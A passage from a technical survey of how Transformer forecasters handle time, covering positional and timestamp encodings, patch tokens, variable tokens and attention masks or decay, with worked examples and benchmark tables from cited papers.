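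Timestamps solve the lag-24 problem. Every six o'clock has the same hour vector, so a head that compares hour vectors can give a high score to lags 24, 48 and 72 at once, whatever the frequencies in $p_i$. Timestamps also help on Mondays, when a fixed preference for lag 24 favours the wrong day, because a head can learn to score Monday paired with Sunday low and Wednesday paired with Tuesday high.

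Encoding the timestamp as a rotation loses this second ability. *T-RoPE* (2026), a paper on recommendation, proves that if the same rule rotates queries and keys by their timestamps, the attention score depends on the timestamps only through the time elapsed between them. Sunday and the following Monday are 24 hours apart, as are Tuesday and Wednesday, so the rotation treats the two pairs alike.

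*Are Data Embeddings effective in time series forecasting?* (Nematirad, Pahwa and Natarajan, 2025) distinguishes three ways to represent the hour: a learned table, fixed sine and cosine vectors for the hour's number, and a linear map of the hour scaled to a small range. The last two make 23:00 and midnight much less similar than other neighbouring hours. With the four frequencies above, the sine and cosine vectors for 22:00 and 23:00 have a dot product of 3.54, but those for 23:00 and midnight have a dot product of only 0.77. A learned table has no such break at midnight, but its vectors don't reflect the similarity of neighbouring hours until the model learns it in training.

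Calendar vectors only cover cycles that follow the calendar. They don't help a model forecast a pump that switches on every 37 minutes, or the sunspot cycle, whose length varies.

### Shuffling the window

If a forecaster uses the order of past values, scrambling them should make its forecasts worse. Zeng and colleagues tested this in 2022 on a linear forecaster and three Transformers of the time, Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer. Autoformer compares stretches of the series instead of single steps, and FEDformer works on the series' frequencies. Both also split off the trend. One test put the past values in random order, and the other swapped the first and second halves of the window. They scrambled the values before the embedding step, so the position and timestamp vectors stayed in place while the values moved. The table shows the average rise in MSE over four horizons.

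| Model | ETTh1, shuffled | ETTh1, halves swapped | Exchange-Rate, shuffled | Exchange-Rate, halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 81% | 5% | 27% | 47% |
| FEDformer | 73% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Autoformer | 57% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Informer | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The Informer figures are calculated from its results at each horizon. The paper's summary rows swap Informer's averages for the two datasets, which is why others sometimes quote a 2% rise on ETTh1.

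Swapping the two halves of a 96-hour ETTh1 window moves every reading by exactly two days, so each one keeps its proper time of day. The linear model lost little accuracy, which suggests that it depended mostly on the daily cycle. Exchange rates have no such cycle, and the latest value is the most useful. The swap moves that value to the middle of the window and puts a much older one at the end, which hurt the linear model more than a random shuffle did.

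Zeng and colleagues concluded that Transformers preserve little temporal order even with positional and timestamp encodings. The Exchange-Rate results support this. At the 96-day horizon, FEDformer and Autoformer had errors of 0.161 and 0.152 with the window intact, while the linear model had an error of 0.133 with the window shuffled. Shuffling could not hurt the two Transformers because they already did not use the last value.

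A small rise in error is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that always predicted the training average would show no rise however its input was changed. Informer's error on ETTh1 ranged from 0.97 to 2.72 in this test, compared with about 1 for such a model, so it was indifferent to order but had also learned very little. The large rise in FEDformer's error shows that it uses order on ETTh1, but not that it does so through attention or encodings, because its frequency processing and trend extraction also depend on order.

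It also matters whether the researchers scrambled only the test windows or the training windows too, which is unclear from the description of the experiment. Scrambling only at test time measures how much a trained model relies on order, while training on scrambled windows measures how well the model can do without it. The researchers cannot have applied the same new order to every window in both training and testing, because a linear model would then learn the same weights in that order and lose no accuracy.

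### Removing the encodings

A more direct test is to remove the encodings. Zeng and colleagues did this on Traffic with a 96-hour window. Their MSE values, averaged over the four horizons, are as follows.

| Model | All embeddings | No positions | No timestamps | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 0.620 | 0.610 | 0.641 | 0.637 |
| Autoformer | 0.648 | 0.628 | 0.756 | 0.979 |
| Informer | 0.764 | 1.250 | 0.924 | 1.348 |

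Informer uses one time step per token and depends heavily on its positional encoding. Timestamps matter more at longer horizons. Without them, the error rose from 0.719 to 0.754 at 96 hours, but from 0.864 to 1.259 at 720 hours. This makes sense for road traffic, because a four-day window often contains no weekend, while a date a month ahead still shows whether the day is a Saturday. Without either encoding, Informer did worse than a constant forecast of the average would, because almost nothing distinguished one future placeholder from another.

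The other two models performed slightly better without positional encodings. Their mechanisms already use the order of the series. FEDformer also barely needed timestamps. So encodings seem to matter most when the rest of the model has the least built-in structure for handling time.

The patch-based PatchTST has a source of order information other than its positional encodings. *Why Attention Fails* (Liang, Zhu and Sun, 2025) compared it with the Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier that cuts a picture into patches in much the same way. Setting the positional encodings to zero after training reduced ViT's accuracy from 89.8% to 32.4% but left PatchTST's MSE at 0.142.

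PatchTST relies less on positional encodings than ViT because of its output layer. ViT classifies an image from a single summary vector, which contains no information about where each patch was unless the encodings supply it. PatchTST concatenates its output vectors before the final matrix, so each patch position has its own fixed weights, just as each time step does in a linear forecaster. The most recent patch and the patch from a day earlier are therefore always weighted according to their positions. The order of steps within a patch is also preserved, because the layer that embeds a patch has its own weight for each step.

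Liang and colleagues also found that in ViT, neighbouring patches had more similar position vectors than distant ones, but in PatchTST similarity had no relation to distance. They infer that attention in PatchTST uses no positional information. The zeroing test supports that, but it doesn't show that better positional information wouldn't help. In the same paper, replacing attention with a plain average hardly changed PatchTST's forecasts on most datasets, so positional encodings can't contribute much through attention on those datasets.

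Nematirad and colleagues removed the whole embedding layer from fifteen forecasters with a 96-step window and tested them on the four ETT datasets. The average MSE fell on all four, by 0.030 on ETTh1 and 0.008 on ETTm2. They report improvement in over 95% of cases, but their own results contradict this, because on ETTm2 the MSE rose in 17 of 60 combinations of model and horizon. The experiment can't isolate the effect of positional encodings, because the layer also projects the measurements and, in many of the models, encodes the timestamps. It does show that on small datasets of this kind the standard embeddings often aren't worth including.

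Other comparisons are harder to apply. In a sales-forecasting test, *Inter-Series Transformer* (2024) did best with continuous date features and no positional encoding. The alternative used categorical date features and a positional encoding, so either difference could explain the result. *Positional Encoding in Transformer-Based Time Series Models* (Irani and Metsis, 2025) compared ten encodings on time series classification. TUPE did best on biomedical signals and a convolution-based relative encoding on motion data, while absolute encodings performed poorly on long series. This ranking may not carry over to forecasting, because a forecast depends on how old each value is, while a classifier has to recognise a shape wherever it occurs.

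### Bayesian time-aware attention

The encodings described so far mostly apply one rule to every window. Lan, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Positional Encoding*, published in October, ask what that costs when the pattern in a series changes. Their starting point is that the exponential of a sum is a product. If $b_{ij}$ is whatever the encoding adds to the score, the attention weight is

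$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\pi_{ij}\,e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_{l}\pi_{il}\,e^{b_{il}}},$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the weight from content alone. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The content gives a prior probability that token $j$ is the relevant one, and $e^{b_{ij}}$ acts as the likelihood of the evidence from timing.

In the three-token example from the introduction, content gave weights of 0.705 to yesterday evening, 0.035 to the early morning and 0.26 to the current hour. An encoding that doubles the likelihood of the current hour changes these weights to 0.56, 0.03 and 0.41.

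Lan and colleagues call an encoding static if $b_{ij}$ doesn't depend on the values in the window. A learned number per lag is static, as are the distance penalties of ALiBi and similar methods. Rotary encoding is not static, because its effect on the score depends on the query and key as well as the lag. In the earlier expansion, the fourth term is static and the two mixed terms are not.

For the theory, they assume a series that is weakly stationary, meaning that its average and its autocovariance (how strongly values a given lag apart vary together) stay the same over time. They represent the evidence from timing by a vector $Z$ with one number per lag. Write $X$ for the window, $Y$ for the future values, $q$ for the distribution of $Z$ that the encoding implies and $p$ for the one that the series implies, whose mean is the autocovariance. Then

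$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(Y\mid X)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y\mid X,Z)] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(Z\mid X)\,\|\,p(Z\mid X))\big].$$

One line of the theorem has a plus before the last term, but the proof gives a minus. The first term on the right measures how well the model forecasts given the evidence. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, so the second term penalises an encoding whose weighting of lags does not match the series. Hourly demand has high autocovariance at lags 24 and 48, and the four-frequency encoding above would match it badly.

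For series that switch between regimes, such as smooth and strongly periodic stretches, a corollary shows that the best static encoding can't have a higher bound than the average obtained by choosing the best encoding for each regime. Its bound is strictly lower when no single encoding comes close to the best in every regime. This is true almost by definition, because a single choice can't beat the best choice for each regime. The theory also holds the attention weights fixed once $Z$ is given, so it leaves out how ordinary attention already adapts to the content of each window. It motivates an adaptive encoding but doesn't prove that the proposed one forecasts better.

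Their method, Bayesian Time-aware Attention (BTA), chooses a mixture of lag preferences for each window and each attention head:

1. Before training, they fix eleven curves over the lag $\tau$. Five fall off smoothly with distance as $-\tau^2/2\ell^2$, each with its own scale $\ell$. Six are periodic, $-2\sin^2(\pi\tau/p)/\eta^2$, with the two strongest periods $p$ in the training data and three widths $\eta$.
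2. For each window, the layer averages its content scores over all pairs of tokens with the same lag, which gives a profile of how strongly the window matches itself at each lag. It also computes the profile's Fourier spectrum.
3. A small network, the router, turns the two into weights for the eleven curves and keeps only the top few.
4. The layer takes the logarithm of the weighted sum of the exponentials of the chosen curves and adds it to the attention scores.

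With $p = 24$ and $\eta = 0.55$, the periodic curve is zero at lags 24 and 48 and falls to −6.6 at lag 12, which cuts the weight there by a factor of more than 700. The curve therefore has the seasonal peak that the sinusoidal encoding lacked.

Lan and colleagues added BTA to three existing forecasters on ETTh1, ETTm1, Weather and a solar power dataset. Averaged over the datasets, MSE fell by 9.7% for Informer, 10.4% for PatchTST and 5.7% for Timer-XL, a pretrained model with rotary encoding. BTA reduced the error in 95 of 96 comparisons across models, datasets, horizons and the two error measures. TimeBridge, a recent model without positional encoding, improved by 2.4% over eight datasets with BTA, and had a lower MSE than ten competing models on seven of them.

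In an ablation on the solar data, TimeBridge alone had an MSE of 0.186. Fixed local curves reduced it to 0.183 and fixed periodic ones to 0.182. Letting the router choose based on the lag profile gave 0.178, and adding the spectrum gave 0.176. Most of the gain came from adapting to the window, as the theory would suggest, though each improvement was small.

The size of the gains depends on the baselines. PatchTST improved most on ETTh1, where its average MSE fell 17.5%, from 0.516 to 0.425. Nematirad and colleagues ran the unmodified PatchTST on the same dataset with the same 96-step window and got 0.470, which would reduce the gain to about 10%.

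Lan and colleagues also built an artificial test in which each series was either smooth or periodic with a 24-step cycle. A small Transformer took 64 steps as input and predicted four. The MSE was 0.234 with a relative encoding, 0.234 with ALiBi, 0.212 with rotary encoding and 0.179 with BTA. BTA had an advantage because its periodic curves started with the correct period of 24. All four models performed best in the last of the 30 training rounds allowed, so they may not have finished learning.

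The same test gives some reason to doubt that the bound is a good guide to accuracy. The bound's estimated value was −352 for the relative encoding and −275 for ALiBi, but their forecast errors were practically the same. The KL term accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two bound values.

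## Local context in the tokens: convolution and patches

Positional and timestamp encodings mark a token's place in time, but each token still holds a single time step, so attention compares isolated readings. To give attention more local context, some forecasting models mix neighbouring steps into the queries and keys, and others make each token a patch of consecutive steps.

### Convolution inside attention

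Li and colleagues, who raised the problem of matching single points in 2019, kept one token per time step and changed how the layer computes queries and keys. Their convolutional self-attention computes the query from the last $k$ tokens, each with its own matrix, instead of from one token:

$$q_t = \sum_{s=0}^{k-1} W^Q_s\,x_{t-s}, \qquad v_t = W^V x_t.$$

The key has the same form as the query but uses its own matrices. The convolution is causal, so neither the query nor the key at step $t$ uses inputs from later steps. The value still comes from one step, and the scores, softmax and averaging are unchanged. With $k=1$, the sum has a single term and the layer is ordinary attention.

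Of the two 50s in the earlier example, one ends a morning rise through 40 and 45, and the other ends an evening fall through 60 and 55. Ordinary attention gives them the same key, but a kernel with weights 1 and −1 on the current and previous values gives the morning 50 a key of +5 and the evening 50 a key of −5. If demand has just risen by 5 again, the query is also +5. With keys and queries measured in units of 5, the scores are 1 for the morning and −1 for the evening, and a softmax turns them into weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

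Both steps still have the value 50, however, so this head outputs 50 whichever step gets more weight. A forecast needs the values that came next. Suppose these were 55 in the morning and 45 in the evening. A key kernel with weights 0, 1 and −1 skips the current step and measures the change just before it, so the step holding 55 has key +5 and the step holding 45 has key −5. The attention weights are again 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is now 53.8. With three steps of context, a single head can match the present to similar earlier moments and copy what followed them, provided training finds such a kernel.

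Li and colleagues tested kernel widths on 370 hourly series of electricity use and 963 hourly series of freeway occupancy, forecasting one day at a time for seven days. Their median loss is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true values. The 90% loss scores a forecast of the 90th percentile and penalizes forecasting too low nine times as much as forecasting too high.

| Kernel width in hours | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
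|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, median loss | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| Electricity, 90% loss | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| Traffic, median loss | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.122 |
| Traffic, 90% loss | 0.089 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.081 |

On traffic the median loss fell by 9%, mostly from adding the previous hour. The loss on electricity barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest that electricity is the easier dataset and that the calendar inputs already held most of what the model needed. The widest kernel, at nine hours, did make the 90% loss on electricity 13% worse. It has more weights to fit, and it also compares longer stretches, which may rule out useful matches. The test period was a single week, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

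The gains were clearer on finer data. On freeway occupancy measured every 20 minutes, Li and colleagues compared models with equal memory. Full attention could fit 254 steps, and its median loss was 0.161. A six-step kernel, covering two hours, lowered it to 0.149. The paper also proposed a sparse attention pattern that skips most past steps. It fit 576 steps in the same memory and gave a loss of 0.147 without convolution and 0.139 with it. The kernel thus helped about as much as more than doubling the history. On 15-minute electricity data with equal sequence lengths, the same kernel reduced the loss from 0.082 to 0.074, a far bigger gain than on the hourly version. The paper describes the finer datasets as noisier, and noise should most affect attention that matches single readings.

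### Patch tokens

Convolutional attention still uses one token per time step, so a 336-step window needs 112,896 attention scores per head. In *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) argued that a single time step, unlike a word, has no meaning of its own. Their model, PatchTST, therefore makes each token a patch of consecutive steps.

1. It separates the variables and runs each one through the same network alone, a design that forecasters call channel independence.
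2. It subtracts the mean of the window and divides by its standard deviation.
3. It repeats the last value $S$ times at the end of the window and cuts the result into patches of length $P$, starting a new one every $S$ steps. The usual settings are $P=16$ and $S=8$, so neighbouring patches overlap by half.
4. It multiplies each patch by a learned matrix and adds a learned position vector.
5. It passes the tokens through a standard Transformer encoder, joins the output vectors into one, maps that to all the future steps at once, and restores the original mean and scale.

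A window of $L$ steps gives

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{L-P}{S} \right\rfloor + 2$$

tokens, which is 42 for a 336-step window and 64 for a 512-step one, hence the paper's title. The scores per head fall from 112,896 to 1,764, a factor of 64. On Traffic, patches cut the training time from 10,040 seconds to 464.

The patch embedding is a convolution 16 steps wide, computed at every eighth step. Unlike the convolution of Li and colleagues, it feeds the values as well as the queries and keys, so attention averages information about whole patches instead of single steps. The embedding also keeps the order of the steps inside a patch. On a three-step patch, the weights −1, 0 and 1 give +10 for the rising sequence 40, 45, 50 and −10 for the falling sequence 60, 55, 50. The model still has to get the order of the patches from the position vectors or the output layer.

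The original experiments on Traffic, at a horizon of 96 hours, show how much each change contributed. All four models treat the variables separately.

| Window | Tokens | Patches | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 96 hours | 96 | No | 0.518 |
| Last 380 hours, every fourth value | 96 | No | 0.447 |
| Last 336 hours | 336 | No | 0.397 |
| Last 336 hours | 42 | Yes | 0.367 |

The longer window, which covers two full weekly cycles, helped four times as much as the patches did. The largest benefit of patches may be that they made long windows computationally practical. On Weather, Traffic and Electricity, patches alone improved accuracy by 0.6% to 10%, depending on the horizon.

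Channel independence, where each patch token covers a single variable, helped PatchTST more on datasets with many variables. On Traffic, which has 862 variables, the MSE was 0.367 with separate variables and 0.595 when each token mixed all of them. On Weather, which has 21, the MSE was 0.152 with separate variables and 0.168 with mixed ones. PatchTST's overall MSE was 21% below the best that earlier Transformers achieved, but that comparison dates from 2022 and combines the effects of patches, separate variables and a long window.

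Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, used linear classifiers, or probes, to find where information about a patch's shape appears in trained models. The probes predicted properties of a patch from the vectors at each stage of the network. Right after the embedding, they predicted whether a patch rose or fell with 95% to 99.9% accuracy. For its variance, its roughness and the evenness of its frequency spectrum, accuracy was only 28% to 55%, where guessing would give 25%. These three properties depend on squares of the values, which a linear embedding can't compute.

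The first Transformer layer raised probe accuracy by 27 percentage points on average, and the feed-forward network contributed about three times as much of that gain as attention. When Kim and Kim reduced each token to a single step, the feed-forward network's contribution nearly vanished, but it returned with two steps per token. A feed-forward network processes each token separately, so it needs at least two values per token to detect any shape. Li and colleagues' traffic results fit this explanation, since their largest gain also came from adding one neighbouring step. The probes show where a property becomes easy to read, but the forecast may not use it.

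### Patch length and the length of the cycle

A 16-step patch spans 16 hours of Electricity, four hours of ETTm1 and less than three hours of Weather. Most forecasters choose the length by trial. Chen, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Patch Attention Wisely*, published a theory of the choice in November, based on a simplified model without softmax in which attention weights depend only on a patch's position. The forecast is then a weighted sum of past values. Arrange its weights in a table $B$ with one row per patch and one column per place within a patch. With $m$ heads,

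$$B_{js} = \sum_{a=1}^{m} \alpha_{aj}\, b_{as}.$$

Each head applies the same pattern of weights $b_a$ inside every patch and can only scale that pattern from patch to patch through $\alpha_{aj}$, so the matrix $B$ has rank at most $m$.

Patches that match a daily cycle work well because weights that repeat daily look the same in every patch. Suppose the window holds 96 hours and a good forecast of the next hour is the average of the values 24, 48, 72 and 96 hours before it. With 24-hour patches, the four weights fall at the same place in each patch, and one head is enough. With 16-hour patches, counting back from the end of each patch, they fall at the eighth place in two patches and the sixteenth in two others, so the model needs two heads. With 32-hour patches it needs three. Chen and colleagues use the term patch aliasing for cases in which different weighting patterns become identical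 from one patch to the next.

PatchTST avoids much of this problem. Its patches are 16 steps long but start every eight steps, so in hourly data the same time of day recurs every third token and the same hour of the week every twenty-first. Its output layer also has separate weights for every patch position. Chen and colleagues prove, for jointly Gaussian data, that if a shared linear map reduces each patch to $m$ numbers, no later network can do better than the best table of rank $m$. PatchTST, however, maps each 16-step patch to 128 numbers, which loses nothing, so a misaligned cycle makes the pattern harder for attention to use but doesn't remove it from the tokens.

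Patches also reduce the number of weights to estimate. A linear forecaster on 144 steps has 144 weights, while the simplified model with one head and 12-step patches has 23, because all patches share a pattern. With $m$ heads and patch length $p$, the count is $m(L/p + p - m)$, as long as $m$ is smaller than both $p$ and the number of patches. It is lowest when $p$ is near $\sqrt{L}$. With single-step tokens, or with one patch covering the whole window, nothing is shared and the count is again 144. When patches share patterns, the model cannot exactly fit a forecast that needs more than $m$ of them.

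Chen and colleagues tested this trade-off by simulating a linear system with three hidden states. With a 144-step window and five training series, the test MSE was 0.194 for 12-step patches, 0.321 for single steps and 0.328 for a single patch. With 200 training series, the errors were 0.170, 0.175 and 0.175, respectively. Sharing weights across patches therefore helps most when data are scarce, like any inductive bias that suits the data. It may matter less on the standard benchmarks, where Liang and colleagues found that PatchTST's error hardly changed with longer patches.

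Fixed patches have a weakness with short events. Suppose demand jumps for one hour during a football final. In a 16-hour patch, that hour is one of 16 inputs, and attention gives the whole patch a single weight, so it can't weight the jump separately. The jump also produces a different vector depending on whether it falls in the third or eleventh hour of the patch, whereas a convolution computed at every step would respond to it the same way wherever it occurred.

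Several groups have therefore proposed adaptive patching, with short patches where the series varies a lot and long ones where it varies little. *Adaptive Patching Is Harder Than It Looks For Time-Series Forecasting* (Zucchi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared three such methods with versions of the same models that used one fixed patch length, tuned on validation data. Across eight datasets and four horizons, 79.2% of the differences in MSE were within 2%. Fixed patches did better in 56% of cases against one method, 72% against another and 38% against the third. Training with fixed patches was also 1.4, 5.7 and 1.07 times as fast, respectively.

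Their explanation is that finer patches don't necessarily reduce the error in a busy stretch, and that with a fixed number of tokens, finer patches in one place mean coarser ones elsewhere. Suppose a region's error is $1/r$ at resolution $r$, and errors in the busy half of a window matter three times as much as errors in the quiet half. If the total loss is scaled to 1 when both halves have resolution 1, moving 20% of the quiet half's resolution to the busy half lowers the loss to 0.94, moving 50% brings it back to 1, and moving 60% raises it to 1.09. An adaptive method can thus choose the right place for the extra resolution and still make the forecast worse by moving too much. Fixed patches remained the usual choice in 2026, including in pretrained forecasters such as TimesFM and Moirai.

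### Whole variables as tokens

The longest possible patch is the whole window. *iTransformer* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses one such token for each variable and lets attention compare the variables with each other. *A K-variate Time Series Is Worth K Words* (2022) had already proposed tokens of this kind. *iTransformer* supports them partly by criticizing the older design, in which a token holds every variable at one time step. In ETT data, such a token mixes oil temperature with electrical load. These are different physical quantities, and one may respond to another only after a delay, so attention between mixed tokens may mean very little.

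In the notation of *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026), the steps for variable $n$ are

$$h_n^0 = \text{Embedding}(X_{:,n}), \qquad H^{l+1} = \text{TrmBlock}(H^l), \qquad \hat{Y}_{:,n} = \text{Projection}(h_n^{\text{last}}).$$

Here $X_{:,n}$ is the variable's whole look-back window, $H^l$ holds the vectors of all the variables at layer $l$, and TrmBlock is an ordinary Transformer block. In ETT data, the attention step computes 7 × 7 scores, one for each pair of variables. A head might learn to pass information from a load token to the oil temperature token.

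The model processes the time dimension only through the embedding, the feed-forward layers and the final projection, with no attention between time steps. The embedding has a separate weight for each step of the window, as a linear forecaster does, so the model needs no positional encoding. *Embedded Decomposed Transformer for explainable multivariate time series forecasting* (2024) explains that, in a model of the same type, the arrangement of the network's neurons already stores the order of the sequence.

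Permutation equivariance is a reasonable assumption when tokens are variables, although it is a handicap when they are time steps. The seven variables in ETT have no natural order, so listing them differently should change only the order of the forecasts.

However, the design has no bias towards locality. Its embedding treats a window as 96 unrelated inputs and would have to learn separately that a steep rise at step 40 resembles one at step 41. It also works only with the window length it was trained on. Attention gives each pair of variables one weight per head for the whole window, so a head can't give more weight to one upstream traffic sensor in the morning and another in the evening. With only one variable, the softmax has a single token, so every weight is 1 and the model reduces to a feed-forward network on the window.

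Kim and Kim's probes show a corresponding shift inside iTransformer, where attention contributed more than the feed-forward network to making a series' properties recoverable. The probes tested for properties of the series before normalisation, which removes each series' mean and scale, so part of this gain may come from attention recovering the missing information from other variables.

### Comparing the designs

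The choice of token also determines how the amount of computation grows. The table gives the number of attention scores per head and layer for a 336-step window.

| Token | What attention compares | ETT, 7 variables | Traffic, 862 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One time step, all variables | Moments | 112,896 | 112,896 |
| One time step, with convolution | Moments with their recent past | 112,896 | 112,896 |
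| One patch of one variable | Stretches of one series | 12,348 | 1,520,568 |
| One whole variable | Variables | 49 | 743,044 |

PatchTST computes its 1,764 attention scores separately for each variable, which takes little compute on ETT and a lot on Traffic. The compute needed for whole-variable attention doesn't depend on the window length.

*Gateformer* (Lan and Oermann, 2025) compares the accuracy of models with a 96-step window, using MSE averaged over horizons of 96 to 720 steps. The paper's model, also called Gateformer, combines patches with whole-variable tokens.

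| Dataset | Variables | PatchTST | iTransformer | Gateformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT, average of four | 7 | 0.381 | 0.383 | 0.373 |
| Exchange-Rate | 8 | 0.367 | 0.360 | 0.326 |
| Weather | 21 | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.253 |
| Electricity | 321 | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.176 |
| Traffic | 862 | 0.481 | 0.428 | 0.412 |

PatchTST and iTransformer perform almost equally on ETT and Weather, and iTransformer is 11% to 13% better on Electricity and Traffic, which have hundreds of variables. But the short input window puts PatchTST at a disadvantage. With 336 input steps, PatchTST averages 0.162 on Electricity and 0.396 on Traffic over the same four horizons in Nie and colleagues' results, better than any model in the table. A fair ranking would need results for the other models at that length.

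Gateformer applies attention between the patches of each variable and a feed-forward network to the variable's whole window. A learned gate mixes the two results into one token per variable. Attention is then applied across these tokens, and a second gate controls how much of its output is kept.

Lan and Oermann removed these parts one at a time and measured the error at a horizon of 96 steps. Without attention between patches, MSE rose on all eight datasets, by 0.001 on Electricity and up to 0.019 on ETTh2. Without the gate on attention between variables, MSE fell slightly on Electricity and Traffic but rose from 0.306 to 0.334 on ETTh2. Information from other variables seems to help when there are hundreds of related series, but with only seven the model seems to need a way to ignore it.

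## Favouring recent time steps: attention masks and decay

An attention mask changes how much weight each token can get, unlike convolution and patches, which change what a token contains. A hard mask excludes some time steps, while a decay gradually lowers a step's weight as it gets older, which makes it a recency bias. Hard masks can also save memory, because the layer can skip the scores that the mask would discard. A decay saves no memory or computation by itself, since the layer still computes every score, so it is only useful if it improves forecasts.

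### How an added score changes the weights

A mask adds a number $f(k)$ to the score of the token $k$ steps back. This multiplies the token's weight by $e^{f(k)}$ before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to one, as with the positional encodings in Lan and colleagues' analysis. The causal mask is the special case where the factor is zero for later steps.

Multiplying a similarity by a decay is equivalent to adding a penalty to the score. *Deep-π* (2026), which introduces a neural network for estimating trend inflation, multiplies the similarity between two months by $\delta^k$, which is the same as adding $k\log\delta$ to the score. The value of $\delta$ is between 0 and 1 and is estimated from the data. *FlatFormer* (2025) uses the same equivalence to build forgetting into a model that predicts students' answers from their earlier ones.

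In the three-token example from the introduction, attention based on content alone assigned six o'clock this evening a weight of 0.705 on yesterday evening, 0.035 on three this morning and 0.26 on itself. The lags are 24, 15 and 0 hours. With $f(k) = -\log(1+k)$, these weights are multiplied by 1/25, 1/16 and 1, and after renormalising they become 0.097, 0.008 and 0.895. With $f(k) = -0.5k$, the current hour gets 0.9999 and yesterday evening almost none.

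Since a decay is finite, a strong enough match in content can still outweigh it, whereas no score can cancel a hard mask. *Deep-π* relies on a decay to let a distant but very similar inflation episode keep substantial weight. In the example, yesterday evening would need a score 3.2 higher to cancel the first penalty and 12 higher to cancel the second.

### LogSparse attention

Li and colleagues, who added convolution to the queries and keys, also wanted to fit longer histories into memory. Full attention over $L$ steps needs memory proportional to $L^2$. In their LogSparse pattern, each step attends only to itself and to earlier steps at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In a 768-step window, each step therefore needs at most 11 attention scores.

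A single layer of this kind can't compare an hour with the same hour yesterday, because 24 is not a power of two, but two layers can, because 24 = 16 + 8. In the first layer, the step 16 hours ago attends to the step 8 hours before it, which is 24 hours ago. In the second layer, the current step attends to the step 16 hours ago and so indirectly receives information from 24 hours ago.

The general proof works the same way. Any lag is a sum of distinct powers of two, given by its binary digits, and each layer can cover one of these powers. A step can therefore receive information from every earlier step within $\lfloor\log_2 L\rfloor+1$ layers, which is 10 for a 768-step window. Because the jumps can come in any order, the number of possible paths also grows quickly with the lag. Total memory grows as $L(\log L)^2$.

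The theorem guarantees that a path exists, but little information may get through it, because what comes from yesterday has to share an intermediate step's vector with everything else that step has averaged. Lag 23 is 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, so a model with only this pattern needs at least four layers to reach it.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues made the pattern denser by letting each step also attend to all of its nearest neighbours and by restarting the pattern in subsequences an eighth as long as the window. For both datasets in the table, that length is exactly one day, which may have made daily lags easier to reach. The table gives the median loss.

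| Attention | Traffic, every 20 minutes: steps | No convolution | With convolution | Electricity, every 15 minutes: steps | No convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, same memory as sparse | 254 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 293 | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| Full, same length as sparse | 576 | 0.147 | 0.139 | 768 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Sparse | 576 | 0.150 | 0.138 | 768 | 0.084 | 0.079 |

For a given window length, the sparse pattern was about as accurate as full attention on Traffic and slightly worse on Electricity. With the same memory, it did better on Traffic because it could fit a longer history. Its 576 steps cover eight days, which include the same weekday in the previous week, while 254 steps cover only three and a half days. On Electricity, the longer history made little difference without convolution, and the memory savings did not improve accuracy.

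### Hard windows

A simpler way to save memory is to let each step attend only to the most recent few. *Local Attention Mechanism* (Aguilera-Martos, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2024) is based on the hypothesis that in a mostly continuous series, attention weights concentrate around the current step anyway. Its layer (LAM) gives each step a window of $4\lceil\log n\rceil$ steps, where $n$ is the sequence length.

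If the logarithm is natural, the window for a 336-step sequence is 24 steps. Since it includes the current step, it reaches back 23 hours in hourly data, one hour short of the same time the day before. As with convolution, stacking layers extends the reach, but information from further back has to pass through the steps in between.

Computing all the scores and then discarding most of them would save no time or memory, so Aguilera-Martos and colleagues cut the queries into blocks of $w$ steps, the length of the window, and multiply each block by only the $2w-1$ keys it could need. For 720 steps and a 28-step window, this takes about 39,600 scores instead of 518,400. Time and memory grow as $n\log n$, and the method needs only ordinary tensor operations.

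The evidence on accuracy is weaker. LAM and Informer's sparse attention were each put into the same plain Transformer and tested on six datasets at five horizons. LAM had the lower error in 37 of 60 comparisons, and its MSE summed over all 30 settings was 28.98, against 34.84 for Informer's attention.

That difference in the totals depends on a single result, at a horizon of 672 steps on ETTm2, where Informer's attention had an MSE of 10.35 and LAM had 1.34. Without it, Informer's attention has the lower total, 24.49 against 27.64. LAM also had a bad result, on ETTh2 at 336 steps, with an MSE of 6.29 against 1.49. Aguilera-Martos and colleagues trained each model once, so these outliers may be unlucky runs. They also report that LAM beat full attention, but the reduction in computation is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

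### Exponential and power-law decay

ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which Press, Smith and Lewis published in 2022 for language models, adds the penalty $f(k) = -\lambda k$ to the attention score of a position $k$ steps back. This multiplies the position's weight, before normalisation, by the exponential decay $e^{-\lambda k}$. Each head has its own fixed rate $\lambda$. In the standard version with eight heads, the rate halves from one head to the next, from 1/2 down to 1/256, so some heads attend mainly to the last few steps and others attend much further back.

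ETSformer, a forecasting model from the same year, goes further and drops the query–key scores. Its exponential smoothing attention weights past steps only by exponential decay, which a simple recurrence can also compute. The model also has a separate frequency-based mechanism.

Hegazy, Mahoney and Erichson (2025), in *Powerformer*, chose a slower decay. They argue that in many physical systems the correlation between two measurements falls as a power of the delay between them, so attention should start from the same assumption. Their main mask is

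$$f(k) = -\alpha\log k, \qquad e^{f(k)} = k^{-\alpha}.$$

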